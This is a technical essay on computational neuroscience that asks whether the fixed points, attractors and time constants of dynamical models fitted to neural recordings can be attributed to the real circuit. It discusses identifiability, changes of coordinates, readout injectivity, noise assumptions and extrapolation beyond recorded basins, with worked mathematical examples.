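# Whether the fixed points of a fitted dynamical model belong to the system that produced the data

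## Fixed points and models fitted to recordings

In a dynamical system, the present state and any outside influences determine how the state will change next. A fixed point is a state that does not change as long as the outside influences stay constant. A pendulum hanging straight down at rest is at a fixed point. Over the past two decades, neuroscientists have come to describe populations of neurons as dynamical systems. They record many neurons at once, adjust the parameters of a mathematical model until it reproduces the recordings, find the model's fixed points, and report that the circuit in the animal has them too. Researchers apply the same approach to artificial neural networks. For example, *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) fits small models to the simulated activity of larger ones.

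A fitted model is a set of equations, so a computer can search it for fixed points. It is doubtful, however, to infer from these that the recorded brain circuit has the same fixed points. Nobody knows the circuit's equations, and a model can match the recorded activity closely and still have fixed points that the circuit lacks.

### Flow fields, fixed points and slow points

The state x of a system with input u changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where f is the rule of motion. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics* (Vyas, Golub and colleagues, 2020), a primer for neuroscientists, begins with a frictionless pendulum, whose state is its position and velocity. Each state is a point on a plane with position on one axis and velocity on the other. An arrow at each point shows which way and how fast the state would move from there, and together the arrows make up the flow field. After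 the pendulum is released, its state follows the arrows except while something, such as a finger, is pushing it. For a neural population, x lists the neurons' firing rates, with one axis per neuron. A flow field with a hundred axes can't be drawn, but it is the same kind of object.

A fixed point is a state x* at which f(x*, u) = 0. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, the paper from which later work mostly takes its method, give an example that one can check by hand:

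dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

Both rates are zero at (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). Nearby states flow into (1, ½) and (−1, −½), so these two points are attractors, or stable fixed points. The origin is a saddle, meaning that states approach it along one direction and move away along another. It lies on the boundary between the states that flow to one attractor and those that flow to the other. A fixed point that states leave in every direction is a repeller.

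Running a system forwards leads to its attractors and running it backwards leads to its repellers, but neither will find a saddle. To find all three, Sussillo and Barak define q(x) = ½|f(x)|², half the squared speed, which is zero only at fixed points. They then minimize q from many starting states, typically states that the system passes through in normal operation. They tried this on a recurrent network, an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, with 1,000 units. It held three bits in memory, each following the sign of the latest pulse on its own input line. From 600 starting states the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three bits. Sixteen were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the network switched between memories by way of them. The other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

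Sometimes the downhill search stops at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. The state still drifts there, but too little to matter over the duration of a task. Slow points can shape activity much as fixed points do. *A ghost mechanism* (2025) analyses slow points where the flow is stable in every direction but one. Such a point draws nearby states into a narrow channel, where they linger.

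Researchers choose how slow a point must be to count as fixed. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring dynamics from neural activity, sets a speed tolerance of 10⁻¹⁵ for a simulated memory task and 10⁻⁹, a million times looser, for recordings from motor cortex. There may be sound numerical reasons for the difference, but a "fixed point" in a paper about recordings can mean a point whose speed fell below a chosen tolerance, which readers have to look up.

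Fixed points are defined with inputs held constant, and they can change when the input changes. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained a 256-unit network to remember a direction through a delay and then respond in that direction. During the delay the network had a ring of fixed points, and the position of its state on the ring stored the direction. When the input that signaled the delay went to zero, the ring rotated so that a position on it now produced an output, although the weights had not changed. A list of a circuit's fixed points is therefore incomplete unless it includes the input under which each one exists.

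A line attractor is a line of fixed points, or of nearly fixed points, to which nearby states return. Only input moves the state along the line, so the shift from each pulse of input remains. The position on the line is therefore a running total of the input, which a circuit needs to add up evidence over time.

### Linearization, eigenvalues and time constants

Near a fixed point x*, the flow is approximately linear. A small displacement δx from x* changes approximately as d(δx)/dt = A δx, where A is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of f at x*. For the approximation to hold, the linear term must outweigh both the curvature of the flow, which limits how large δx may be, and any speed remaining at x* itself. At a true fixed point that speed is zero, so the approximation always holds in some neighbourhood. At a slow point the speed is not zero, so the approximation can hold only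 in a shell around the point, far enough out for the linear term to exceed that speed and close enough in for the curvature not to matter.

A displacement along an eigenvector of A grows or shrinks without changing direction, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. In continuous time it shrinks if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative and grows if the real part is positive. If the eigenvalue has an imaginary part, the state also rotates. In Sussillo and Barak's two-variable example, the Jacobian at (1, ½) has rows (−1, 0) and (½, −1). Both eigenvalues are −1, so the point is stable. At the origin the rows are (0, 1) and (½, −1), and the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. Displacements grow in one direction and shrink in the other, so the origin is a saddle.

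Most models of recordings move in steps, one per time bin, so an eigenvalue λ multiplies the displacement at every step. The displacement shrinks if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. This rule is easy to confuse with the one for continuous time, where an eigenvalue of 0.95 means growth instead of decay.

The time constant τ is how long a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% (1/e) of its size. In continuous time τ = −1/Re(λ). In discrete time with bins of length Δt,

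τ = −Δt / ln|λ|.

For λ = 0.95 and bins of 10 ms, ln 0.95 is about −0.0513, so τ is about 195 ms. An eigenvalue of 0.99 gives a time constant of about one second, and 0.999 gives about ten seconds. With an eigenvalue of exactly 1, a displacement never decays, as happens along a perfect line attractor. Near 1, an error of less than 1% in the eigenvalue can turn a one-second time constant into a ten-second one, so a long time constant estimated from a fitted model should be reported with its uncertainty.

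The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this approach. It states that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linearization near a hyperbolic fixed point, which is one with no eigenvalue exactly on the border between growth and decay. The theorem does not cover line attractors, the structure that neuroscientists most often look for, because they have an eigenvalue on that border. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) acknowledges this gap for non-hyperbolic points and adds that it has not seemed to cause much trouble in practice.

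A linearization may also be inaccurate far from its fixed point. Vyas and colleagues show an oscillator with three fixed points whose linearizations are good nearby and poor on the wide orbits around them. But Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies and found one fixed point in the middle of each oscillation, far from the path, where the linearization's rotation rate still closely matched the wave's frequency. When the network's equations are known, it is easy to check which case applies.

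### The parts of a fitted model

A typical fitted model, such as the one that Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) tested in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, has four parts. Its input is the count of each neuron's spikes in short time bins. An encoder, which in their model is a small recurrent network, takes in a whole stretch of counts and produces a starting value for the latent state, a list of the model's own variables that is usually much shorter than the list of neurons. The dynamics update the latent state from one bin to the next. A readout converts the latent state in each bin into a firing rate for every neuron, in their model by a weighted sum followed by an exponential, which keeps the rates positive. A noise model, here the Poisson distribution, gives the probability of the observed count at a given rate.

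Training adjusts the first three parts together to make the observed spikes as probable as possible. To find fixed points, the researcher then sets the encoder aside and uses the fitted dynamics to search the latent space. The training objective has no term for fixed points, or for the flow away from the paths that the model followed in reproducing the data.

Models differ mainly in the dynamics, and the choice limits which fixed points are possible at all:

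| Class | How the latent state moves | Fixed points it can have |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A matrix multiplies the state at each step | One, unless an eigenvalue equals 1 |
| Switching linear | Several linear rules take turns | Usually one per rule, perhaps outside the region where that rule applies |
| GRU-based | A gated recurrent unit mixes the old state with a proposed new one | Many |
| Neural ODE | A feedforward network gives the state's rate of change | Many |
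| Low-rank recurrent | A recurrent network whose weight matrix has only a few independent directions | Many, all within those few directions |
| Gaussian process | A prior favours smooth functions, either for the latent path or for the flow | None if the prior is on the path alone; many if it is on the flow |

### Networks trained on a task and models fitted to activity

Neuroscientists train recurrent networks in two ways, which Vyas and colleagues call task-based modeling and data modeling. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of models of movement, uses the terms "goal-driven" and "data-driven". In task-based modeling, the researcher supplies inputs and the outputs the network should produce, and training finds weights that produce those outputs, without using recordings. In data modeling, the researcher supplies recordings, and training finds weights that reproduce them. The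 resulting networks may have the same form, and the same software will find fixed points in both.

The 26 fixed points of the three-bit memory network belong to that network. Sussillo and Barak had its equations and could check their interpretation on the same network they had analysed. They raised the strength of an input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1 and watched the state pass closer and closer to a saddle until it switched to the next memory.

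*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers a task in which a network must add up one of two noisy input streams, depending on a cue. Networks trained on this task have consistently developed two line attractors, but the paper presents a solution that has none. Its fixed points are unstable and oscillatory, and the network does not use them, at least directly, to hold the running total. So even here the finding does not extend to the task, and an animal that performs it well may or may not have line attractors.

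Fitting a model to recordings involves two systems, the circuit with its unknown rule f and the model with its own rule f̂. Solving f̂(z*) = 0 for the latent state z* gives a fixed point of f̂, not necessarily of f. Vyas and colleagues describe the hoped-for link between the two as linear approximations explaining the trained network, "and through it f". They also correctly note that recurrent networks can approximate any f with high accuracy. This guarantees that some setting of the weights would match the circuit, but not that training on a limited set of recordings will find that setting.

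Passing z* through the readout gives a pattern of firing rates. If the fixed point belongs to the circuit, the recorded neurons should stay near this pattern whenever they come close to it under the same input. If the fixed point is also stable, they should return to the pattern after a small disturbance, at the rate given by the Jacobian. A good fit does not test these predictions, which sometimes concern states that no one has recorded.

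Versteeg and colleagues tested whether a network trained to reproduce another's activity arrives at the same dynamics, and so the same fixed points. Using simulated spikes from systems with known equations, they found that this does not hold in general and that the outcome depended on the architecture of the fitted model. There was reason to expect a match, because many biological and artificial networks seem to solve tasks with simple, low-dimensional dynamics, and Versteeg and colleagues call the hypothesis natural.

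*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* fits linear models to recordings from prefrontal cortex during a decision task and to the activity of a network trained on that task. The cortical fits had many slowly decaying directions and the network fits had substantially fewer, so the trained network is not a good stand-in for the cortex. But the network fits still had more than one slow direction, although the network integrated along a single line. That line was curved, and a linear model needs more than one direction to represent a curved line.

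### What attractors would explain, and how the inference fails

Inferring a circuit's fixed points from a fitted model is appealing because they give a simple explanation of the activity of hundreds of neurons. An attractor explains how neurons can hold a memory after a stimulus ends, because their activity returns to the same pattern after small disturbances. A line attractor explains how a circuit can add up evidence or reward, and a saddle between two attractors explains how it can commit to one of two choices. *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations* fits a recurrent network to calcium imaging, which tracks the activity of individual cells by their fluorescence, and infers a line attractor that integrates the history of rewards. Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, drew a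 similar conclusion about aggression in mice from a switching linear model.

Such conclusions may be right. But Miller (2016), in *Dynamical systems, attractors, and neural circuits*, had already warned that sparsely sampled data can be consistent with a variety of dynamical processes, and Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026), in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, report that fitted models with invented features often reproduce activity better than models without them. The trouble does not need a large circuit, either. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) asks whether models trained on current and voltage can recover the hidden states and dynamics of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a single neuron fires, and concludes that recovering the states does not certify the mechanism. A fixed point can fail to carry over from the fitted model to the recorded system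 in at least five ways:

- Different latent systems can produce the same activity through their readouts, so the data may fit a model with the fixed point and a model without it equally well.
- The fixed point may lie in a region that the recorded activity never visited, where the model's flow is pure extrapolation.
- The class of model may impose the result, as when a linear model with no eigenvalue equal to 1 returns exactly one fixed point for a circuit that has several or none.
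- Neurons that nobody recorded may do part of the work, so that a circuit which integrates by other means looks, from the recorded part, as if it had a line attractor.
- An input that nobody measured may hold the activity in place, and a model that lacks this input will attribute the persistence to a fixed point of the circuit's own.

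## What a perfect fit can and cannot determine

Suppose a laboratory could record a circuit indefinitely, without noise and from every state the circuit can occupy, and a fitted model reproduced every firing rate exactly. Some properties of the model's fixed points would then be facts about the circuit, but others would still depend on how the researcher set the model up or where training happened to stop. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would single out one set of equations, or one class of sets that are equivalent for the purpose at hand. Identifiability comes before any question about sample size, because if unlimited data can't identify the model, a larger sample won't either.

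### The same activity in different coordinates

Take a model with latent state z, dynamics dz/dt = f(z) and readout g, so that the predicted firing rates are g(z). Now describe each state by new coordinates w = h(z), where h gives every z its own w, so that h⁻¹ can recover z from w. By the chain rule, w changes at the rate h′(z) f(z), where h′(z) is the matrix of partial derivatives of h. The model in the new coordinates is

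dw/dt = h′(z) f(z), with z = h⁻¹(w)
rates = g(h⁻¹(w))

If the old model starts at z₀ and the new one at h(z₀), they predict identical rates at every moment, because the new readout first undoes the change of coordinates. Mathematicians call two such systems conjugate. For discrete-time models, *Beyond DSA* (2026) defines conjugacy by the equation h∘f = g∘h, where f and g are the step rules of the two systems. This means that taking a step with f and then relabelling the state with h gives the same result as relabelling first and then taking a step with g. Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, derive the continuous-time formula for algorithms that learn variables from images, and point out that the equations in the learned variables can have any form, however simple the original ones were. Versteeg, Sedler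 and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, call the search for a unique latent system futile for this reason.

Fixed points come through the change well, provided that h and its inverse are both smooth. The matrix h′(z) is then invertible, so h′(z) f(z) is zero only where f(z) is zero, and the new model has exactly as many fixed points as the old one. Differentiating the new rule at a fixed point gives two terms. One of them contains f(z*), which is zero. The other gives the new Jacobian,

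B = h′(z*) A h′(z*)⁻¹,

where A is the old Jacobian. Matrices that differ in this way have the same eigenvalues, so stability and time constants carry over. The firing rates at the fixed point carry over too, since both readouts return g(z*).

A perfect fit does not determine the positions of fixed points or the distances between them, because a smooth change of coordinates h can move a fixed point anywhere, bring two attractors close together or bend a straight line attractor into an arc. It can also change how a disturbance appears to develop. The linear system whose matrix has rows (−1, 10) and (0, −2) has eigenvalues −1 and −2, so every disturbance eventually dies out, but a displacement of size 1 along the second axis first grows to about 2.5. Such dynamics are called non-normal, meaning that the eigenvectors are not at right angles. With the eigenvectors as axes, the matrix is diagonal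 and the same displacement only shrinks. The growth is a property of the circuit if it appears in firing rates, but if it appears only in the latent space, it is an effect of the chosen coordinates.

At a slow point f is not zero, so the extra term in the Jacobian remains. For a single variable, changing coordinates to w = h(x) changes the slope of the flow at a given state by f·h″/h′. For example, the system dx/dt = 0.01 + x² has no fixed point, and its speed is lowest at x = 0. In the coordinate w = eˣ, the slowest state corresponds to x ≈ −0.005, and the slope at the old slow point is 0.01 instead of 0. These differences are small because the drift is small, but the scale of the coordinates matters more. Multiplying every latent variable by 1,000 multiplies the speed by 1,000 and q, half the squared speed, by a million. Two papers that use the same speed tolerance may therefore accept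 quite different points as fixed, and readers can't compare the tolerances unless both papers also report how large the latent variables are.

### An example with three fixed points

The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has fixed points at 0, 1 and −1. The derivative of the right-hand side is 1 − 3x², so the eigenvalue is 1 at 0, which is unstable, and −2 at 1 and −1, which are attractors. Suppose one neuron's activity, measured relative to a baseline, equals x³. A model with latent variable x and a readout that cubes it fits this activity perfectly.

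So does a model whose latent variable is the activity itself, y = x³, with a readout that leaves y unchanged. Its dynamics are

dy/dt = 3x²(x − x³) = 3y − 3y^(5/3).

The fixed points are again 0, 1 and −1. The slope is now 3 − 5y^(2/3), which is still −2 at the attractors but 3 at the origin. A small x that grows like eᵗ has a cube that grows like e³ᵗ, so the second model leaves the origin at three times the rate. The theorem about eigenvalues applies at 1 and −1, where the inverse, x = y^(1/3), is smooth, but not at the origin, where the inverse is infinitely steep. More generally, if y has the sign of x and the size |x|^p, the eigenvalue at the origin is p, which can be any positive number.

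Both models fit the neuron perfectly, so choosing between an eigenvalue of 1 and one of 3 requires an assumption about the readout. The usual assumption is that the readout has a smooth inverse. This rules out the cubing readout, which is flat at the origin, and leaves the model with eigenvalue 3. An exponential readout, used in most models of spike counts, has a smooth inverse as long as every latent direction changes the weighted sum for at least one neuron. A readout that saturates comes close to violating the assumption wherever most neurons are near their minimum or maximum rate, so estimates of time constants there are less reliable.

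How much we can claim about fixed points therefore depends on which changes of coordinates remain possible. An affine change, w = Lz + b, can stretch, rotate, skew and shift the latent space but can't bend it.

| Property | Change continuous both ways | Change smooth both ways | Affine change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixed points | kept | kept | kept |
| Firing rates at a fixed point | kept | kept | kept |
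| Attractor, saddle or repeller | kept | kept | kept |
| Eigenvalues and time constants | can change | kept | kept |
| Straightness of a line attractor | can change | can change | kept |
| Distances between fixed points | can change | can change | can change |

### Latent variables that leave no trace

The argument so far assumes that h is invertible, and therefore that the two models have the same number of latent variables. We can add to the first model a second latent variable v, which follows dv/dt = v − v³ and affects neither x nor any firing rate. The model still predicts the same activity, but it now has nine fixed points instead of three, because each fixed point of x can be paired with v at −1, 0 or 1. Four of the nine are attractors, four are saddles and the one at the origin is a repeller.

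The rule for v could have been anything. With dv/dt = 0, each of the three fixed points becomes a line of fixed points, and the lines at x = 1 and x = −1 are line attractors. With dv/dt = u, where u is the stimulus, the model adds up the stimulus along those lines, as researchers who study evidence accumulation hope to find. With dv/dt = 1, v increases forever, so the model has no fixed points, even though its predicted activity can stay constant at the value for x = 1. An unconstrained latent variable can therefore increase the number of fixed points, make it infinite or reduce it to zero.

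A model can have the wrong number of fixed points even without a spare variable. Suppose that a neuron's rate is r = x², with x as before. Then dr/dt = 2r − 2r², which depends only on r and has fixed points at 0 and 1. A model with latent variable x and a squaring readout has three fixed points, and a model with latent variable r has two, but both fit perfectly. Because x = 1 and x = −1 give the same rate, no recording of that neuron could show whether the circuit has one attractor or two.

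A readout is injective if different latent states always produce different firing rates. Squaring is not injective, and neither is a readout that ignores v. Versteeg and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that the problem is worse in practice than these examples suggest, because training pushes models towards it. If the latent state can change without affecting the predicted rates, the model can improve its reconstruction by adding latent activity that the real system lacks, for example by storing information in a direction the readout ignores and feeding it into the rates later. No term in the training objective penalizes this. With an injective readout, any added activity must also appear in the predicted rates, which usually makes the fit worse.

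Many common readouts are not injective. A weighted sum that maps 100 latent variables to 50 neurons can't be, and models built on recurrent networks often need many latent variables to capture complex dynamics. A feedforward network used as the readout can map different latent states to the same activity in ways that are hard to detect. Versteeg and colleagues instead pad the latent state with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, then warp it in 20 small steps, each of which can in principle be reversed. Injectivity is guaranteed only if each step changes nearby states by similar enough amounts. They do not enforce this condition, but they found that the readout stayed approximately injective at every latent dimension they tried. On simulated data, their model recovered fixed points better than models with other readouts.

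Even without an injective readout, a variable like v can be ruled out if the system is observable, which in control theory means that its outputs over time determine its state. For example, a camera that records only the position of a pendulum does not have an injective readout, because the bob passes through the same position at different velocities, but the velocity can be worked out from two successive frames. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, use the same idea when several latent states give the same observation, by feeding their model several successive time points at once.

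Even with an injective readout, an extra latent variable can add false fixed points to a model that fits perfectly. Suppose that any nonzero value of v would change some neuron's rate, so that the readout is injective, and that v follows dv/dt = v³ − v, for which zero is stable. If the model starts every trial at v = 0, v stays there and the fit is perfect. The model still has nine fixed points, six of them with v at 1 or −1. A minimal model, one with no more latent variables than the activity requires, would not have these six. A reader can catch them by passing them through the readout, because they predict firing patterns that never occur in the recordings. This check fails when v has no effect on the rates, because all nine fixed points then predict the same three patterns as the real ones.

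### Uniqueness without noise

The oldest uniqueness result concerns linear systems, with steps z′ = Az + Bu and output Cz, where z′ is the next state and u is a known input. A linear model is minimal exactly when the input can move the state in every direction and every direction of the state affects the output over time. Two minimal models with the same response to every input can differ only by an invertible matrix L, which turns A into LAL⁻¹, B into LB and C into CL⁻¹, so both models have the same eigenvalues.

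If the model is not minimal, one can choose coordinates that isolate the surplus variables, as *On the optimal control of non-expansive or passive systems* (2017) does in an appendix. Some latent variables then form a block that never affects the output, so the data do not constrain that block's eigenvalues. A linear model of 10 ms bins with one variable too many can therefore have an eigenvalue of 0.999, which means a ten-second time constant, without any basis in the recordings. A variable with tiny readout weights that barely affects the output is almost as bad, because its eigenvalue is estimated from a signal that may be smaller than the noise.

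Recordings seldom meet the conditions of the linear theorem. An experimenter knows the stimulus but not the input that the recorded area receives from the rest of the brain, and circuits are not linear. The theorem can still support an estimate of time constants near a single fixed point, but it can't be used to determine how many fixed points a circuit has.

Some of this carries over to nonlinear systems. For Nash systems, whose rules are smooth functions that satisfy polynomial equations, *Local Nash Realizations* (2013) proves that a model is minimal exactly when it is reachable and observable, in a suitable algebraic sense. *On real and observable rational realizations of input-output equations* (2023) treats models whose rules are ratios of polynomials. It shows that if one observable model exists, every other model of the same input–output equation can be obtained from it by substituting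 new variables. In the squaring example, the model in r is observable, and substituting r = x² produces the model with three fixed points. Showing that a model is observable therefore gives a researcher good reason to prefer its count of fixed points to that of a model in which distinct states are indistinguishable.

Many researchers hope that preferring simple equations will pick out the right coordinates. Trenta and colleagues prove a result of this kind for polynomial dynamics. They assume that an algorithm has already separated the true variables, so that each learned variable depends on only one of them, through an invertible polynomial. If the learned equations then have as few terms as the true ones, ignoring factors that involve only the equation's own variable, each true variable equals a constant times a power of the learned one.

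That is still enough freedom to change an eigenvalue. Substituting x = s³ into dx/dt = x − x³ gives

ds/dt = (s − s⁷)/3,

which is also a polynomial with two terms. Its eigenvalue at the origin is 1/3 instead of 1, while the attractors keep −2. Nor is there much reason to expect neural dynamics to be sparse polynomials. Versteeg and colleagues doubt that sparse symbolic equations are necessarily an advantage in modeling the brain at all.

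### Uniqueness from assumptions about noise

The strongest recent theorems rely on randomness in the dynamics rather than noise in the measurements. Suppose x receives a random Gaussian kick at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.1 wherever x is. In the coordinate y = x³, the same kicks have a standard deviation of about 0.3 near x = 1 and about 0.075 near x = 0.5. If a theorem assumes Gaussian kicks of constant size, x can be the latent variable but y cannot. Rotating, stretching or shifting the latent space keeps the kicks Gaussian and constant in size, but bending it does not, so these theorems determine the latent space up to an affine change.

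Noise also makes the choice of coordinates matter more for fixed points. Let x be the position along a perfect line attractor, where only noise moves it, with a variance of 0.01 per unit of time. Because eˣ curves upward, an upward kick raises it more than an equal downward kick lowers it, so w = eˣ grows on average by 0.5% per unit of time. A researcher who models w will find slow growth with a time constant of 200 units and no line of fixed points. With noise, even a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can remove a fixed point of the average dynamics, and the guarantees for noise-free dynamics hold only approximately.

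González Laiz and colleagues obtain affine uniqueness through contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell the true next observation from observations taken at random times. Their model has an encoder and a dynamics rule, which predicts the next latent state. They assume that the true step rule f is bijective, so that no two states lead to the same next state and every state has a predecessor; that the readout is injective and free of measurement noise; that the kicks are Gaussian with constant covariance Σ; and that training reaches the best possible solution on unlimited data. The fitted rule f̂ then satisfies

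f̂(x) = L f(L⁻¹(x − b)) + b,

so every fixed point x* of f appears in the fitted model at Lx* + b, with the same eigenvalues. Because the training objective treats all directions in the latent space alike, L must also rescale the latent space until the kicks have equal size in every direction. Only a rotation or reflection and a shift remain free, which means that this theorem fixes distances between attractors too, in units of the noise.

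Their simulations agree with the theorem. On a million samples from a noisy linear system, the method recovered the latent variables with an R² of about 99% when it used a linear dynamics rule, and about 74% when it assumed that the state does not change. A million 10 ms bins amount to nearly three hours of continuous recording, which is feasible. The assumption of no measurement noise is harder to accept, because most neurons fire at most one spike in a 10 ms bin, and no encoder can recover the exact latent state from such counts.

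Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*, remove this obstacle in theory. They use the known result that, for several common kinds of measurement noise, including Poisson noise in spike counts, the distribution of the measurements determines the distribution of the underlying rates. They then show that two models with the same distribution of rates and the same latent dimension differ only by an affine change, if both have a smooth injective readout with a smooth inverse, Gaussian kicks of constant covariance and an average step rule whose Jacobian is invertible at some point. The condition on the inverse excludes the cubing readout of the earlier example. If experiments also set some latent variables directly, cutting them off from their own past, the models can differ only by reordering, scaling and shifting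 the variables, provided that for every pair of variables some intervention sets exactly one of them. An affine change already preserves the number of fixed points and their eigenvalues, so determining these doesn't require interventions.

The theorem applies to the complete distribution of the data, which no finite recording provides. Tolle and colleagues simulated a system with two attractors and trained a model of the right class on data with no interventions and with up to about 600. Without interventions, the model recovered the latent paths at close to chance level, and recovery rose almost to the maximum as interventions were added. The usual measure of fit, how well the model reconstructs activity it has seen, stayed near its maximum even when recovery failed. Interventions helped partly because they sent the state to places it would otherwise rarely have visited. A paper that applies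 this theorem to recordings therefore needs to offer more than a list of satisfied assumptions.

Fitted models often switch between several rules. Nair and colleagues, for example, inferred a line attractor for aggression from such a model. In *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023) prove uniqueness for systems in which a discrete state selects the rule at each step. Each rule must give Gaussian steps whose mean and covariance are analytic functions of the current latent state, and no two rules may be identical. The readout must be piecewise linear, continuous and injective, and the measurement noise must be additive with a known distribution. The rules are then unique up to their order and one affine change shared by all of them, so each rule keeps its fixed points and their eigenvalues.

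This result is strong partly because it assumes the dynamics are analytic. An analytic function, such as a polynomial or a sine, is determined everywhere by its exact values in any small region, so perfect knowledge of the dynamics in one place would reveal fixed points in another. Measured values are never exact, and extrapolating from them in this way is hopeless, so in practice the theorem does not justify believing in fixed points far from the data. The assumption about measurement noise suits calcium imaging better than spike counts, whose variability depends on the firing rate. Balsells-Rodas and colleagues acknowledge that their training method is not guaranteed in general to converge to the right answer and is highly sensitive to its settings.

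The 2023 training method also makes the switches independent of the latent state. But in many models of neural data, the latent state decides which rule applies, and we can tell whether a rule's fixed point lies in the region where that rule operates only in those models. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers this case. Its theorem also determines the number of latent variables, which most other theorems take as given, and allows any invertible readout that combines the latent state with noise.

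This requires a longer list of assumptions about the dynamics. Somewhere in the latent space, every rule must be more likely than not to stay in force, and each rule must make some sequences of states much more probable than the other rules do. Each rule must also have a direction in which its kicks are at least as large as those of any other rule. If the sizes of the kicks vary enough from rule to rule, the variables are determined up to reordering, scaling and a shift. According to the 2026 paper, the condition on sequences does not extend easily to arbitrary nonlinear dynamics, and nobody can check it on a recording without already knowing the rules. The paper's model also can't produce spike counts, because its readout is an invertible continuous function of continuous variables, which can't output only whole numbers.

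Two other papers extend the same strategy. *Disentangling Continuous-Time Latent Dynamics* (2026) proves that the latent variables of a continuous-time system are unique up to order, scale and shift if the system is observed under two levels of noise and the ratio between the levels is different for every latent variable. To apply this to a recording, an experimenter would need two conditions that change the noise in this way, and could not directly confirm that they do. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) trains networks so that their prediction errors are Gaussian, which should recover the latent variables up to an affine transformation. In a simulated nonlinear task, recovery was only approximate.

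It is convenient to assume that the noise in a brain area is Gaussian and constant in size, but there is little direct evidence for this. Much of what a model treats as noise is input from elsewhere, which is often correlated over time and may be stronger in some states than in others. If the assumption is wrong, the fitted model will use whichever coordinates make its errors look most Gaussian, and these may not be the coordinates in which the circuit has its line attractor.

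The noise-based theorems also do not apply to the many fitted models whose latent dynamics are deterministic, such as the neural ODE of Versteeg and colleagues. For these models, no amount of data can rule out a smooth change of latent coordinates that has a smooth inverse. Such a change can bend a line attractor or move two memories closer together, so the fit cannot establish that a line attractor is straight or that two memories lie far apart in the latent space. The fit can still support claims about the number of attractors, their firing patterns or their time constants, if the readout is injective and the model has no surplus variables.

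## Checking that the data reach the fixed point

Recordings cover only some of the states a circuit can occupy, because an animal performs a few versions of one task and its neural activity follows similar paths on every trial. Training constrains the model's flow only along those paths, so a fixed point elsewhere is an extrapolation, even if the model fits the data well.

If every trial of the earlier example, dx/dt = x − x³, starts between 0.9 and 1.1, the data look almost the same as data from dx/dt = −2(x − 1). The line has the same fixed point at 1 with the same eigenvalue, −2. At x = 1.1 the cubic gives −0.231 and the line gives −0.200, and the trajectories starting there differ even less, by at most 0.004 on their way to 1. Yet the cubic also has fixed points at −1 and 0, which the line lacks. A single trial starting at −0.5 would distinguish them, because the cubic sends it to −1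 and the line sends it to 1.

A model that fits more closely near x = 1 can have a false fixed point elsewhere. The parabola −2(x − 1) − 3(x − 1)² gives −0.230 at x = 1.1, within 0.001 of the cubic, but it also has an unstable fixed point at x = 1/3, where the cubic's flow is about 0.30. The line fits less well, but its only fixed point is the true one at x = 1.

### Attractors that models miss or invent

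The states that flow to an attractor make up its basin of attraction, and a recording may lie entirely within one basin. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, ask what a model can learn from such a recording about the other basins. They start the model and the true system from the same states, spread over the whole state space, and compare their long-run behavior. Their statistical error measures how much the two systems differ in the time they spend in each part of the state space. Their topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends in the wrong place, in the wrong kind of attractor or with clearly the wrong stability. If the model lacks an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. A model that lacks a memory state with a small basin can therefore score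 well, and a test on held-out trials from the recorded basin won't reveal that the state is missing.

Göring and colleagues also prove that, among models flexible enough to represent any smooth flow, infinitely many fit the recorded basin perfectly and are wrong elsewhere. This is because smoothly changing the flow in a region without data doesn't change any prediction about the data. The result holds for any loss function.

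Göring and colleagues' main test is the Duffing oscillator, a damped object that can come to rest in either of two wells, with a saddle between them. They trained three common kinds of model on four trajectories from one basin, 50 times each. The models reproduced the training trajectories but failed in the other basin. Adding data from the same basin did not help, but adding data from both basins quickly did. The researchers then took 20 models that were accurate in both basins and continued training each one 20 separate times on data from one basin only. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed.

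Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, report a success on a version of the same oscillator. They used a reservoir computer, a recurrent network whose random internal weights stay fixed while training fits only a linear readout, and which then runs on its own predictions. They trained a 75-unit network on ten trajectories that all ended at the attractor at x = −3.16. The network found the other attractor, at 3.16, and assigned most starting states to the correct basin. The training trajectories started at positions and velocities up to 10 units from zero. When they reduced this range to 4 units, the network missed the attractor at 3.16 and sent trajectories to a spurious one near 1.11.

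Trajectories in one basin can pass through both wells of the oscillator, which helps to explain the success. An object released at rest from x = 10 or x = −10 has enough energy to cross both wells on its first swing. By symmetry, these two trajectories come to rest in opposite wells, so one of them belongs to the training basin, and it crosses the well that contains the unseen attractor. A researcher should therefore check which states the trajectories pass through as well as where they end.

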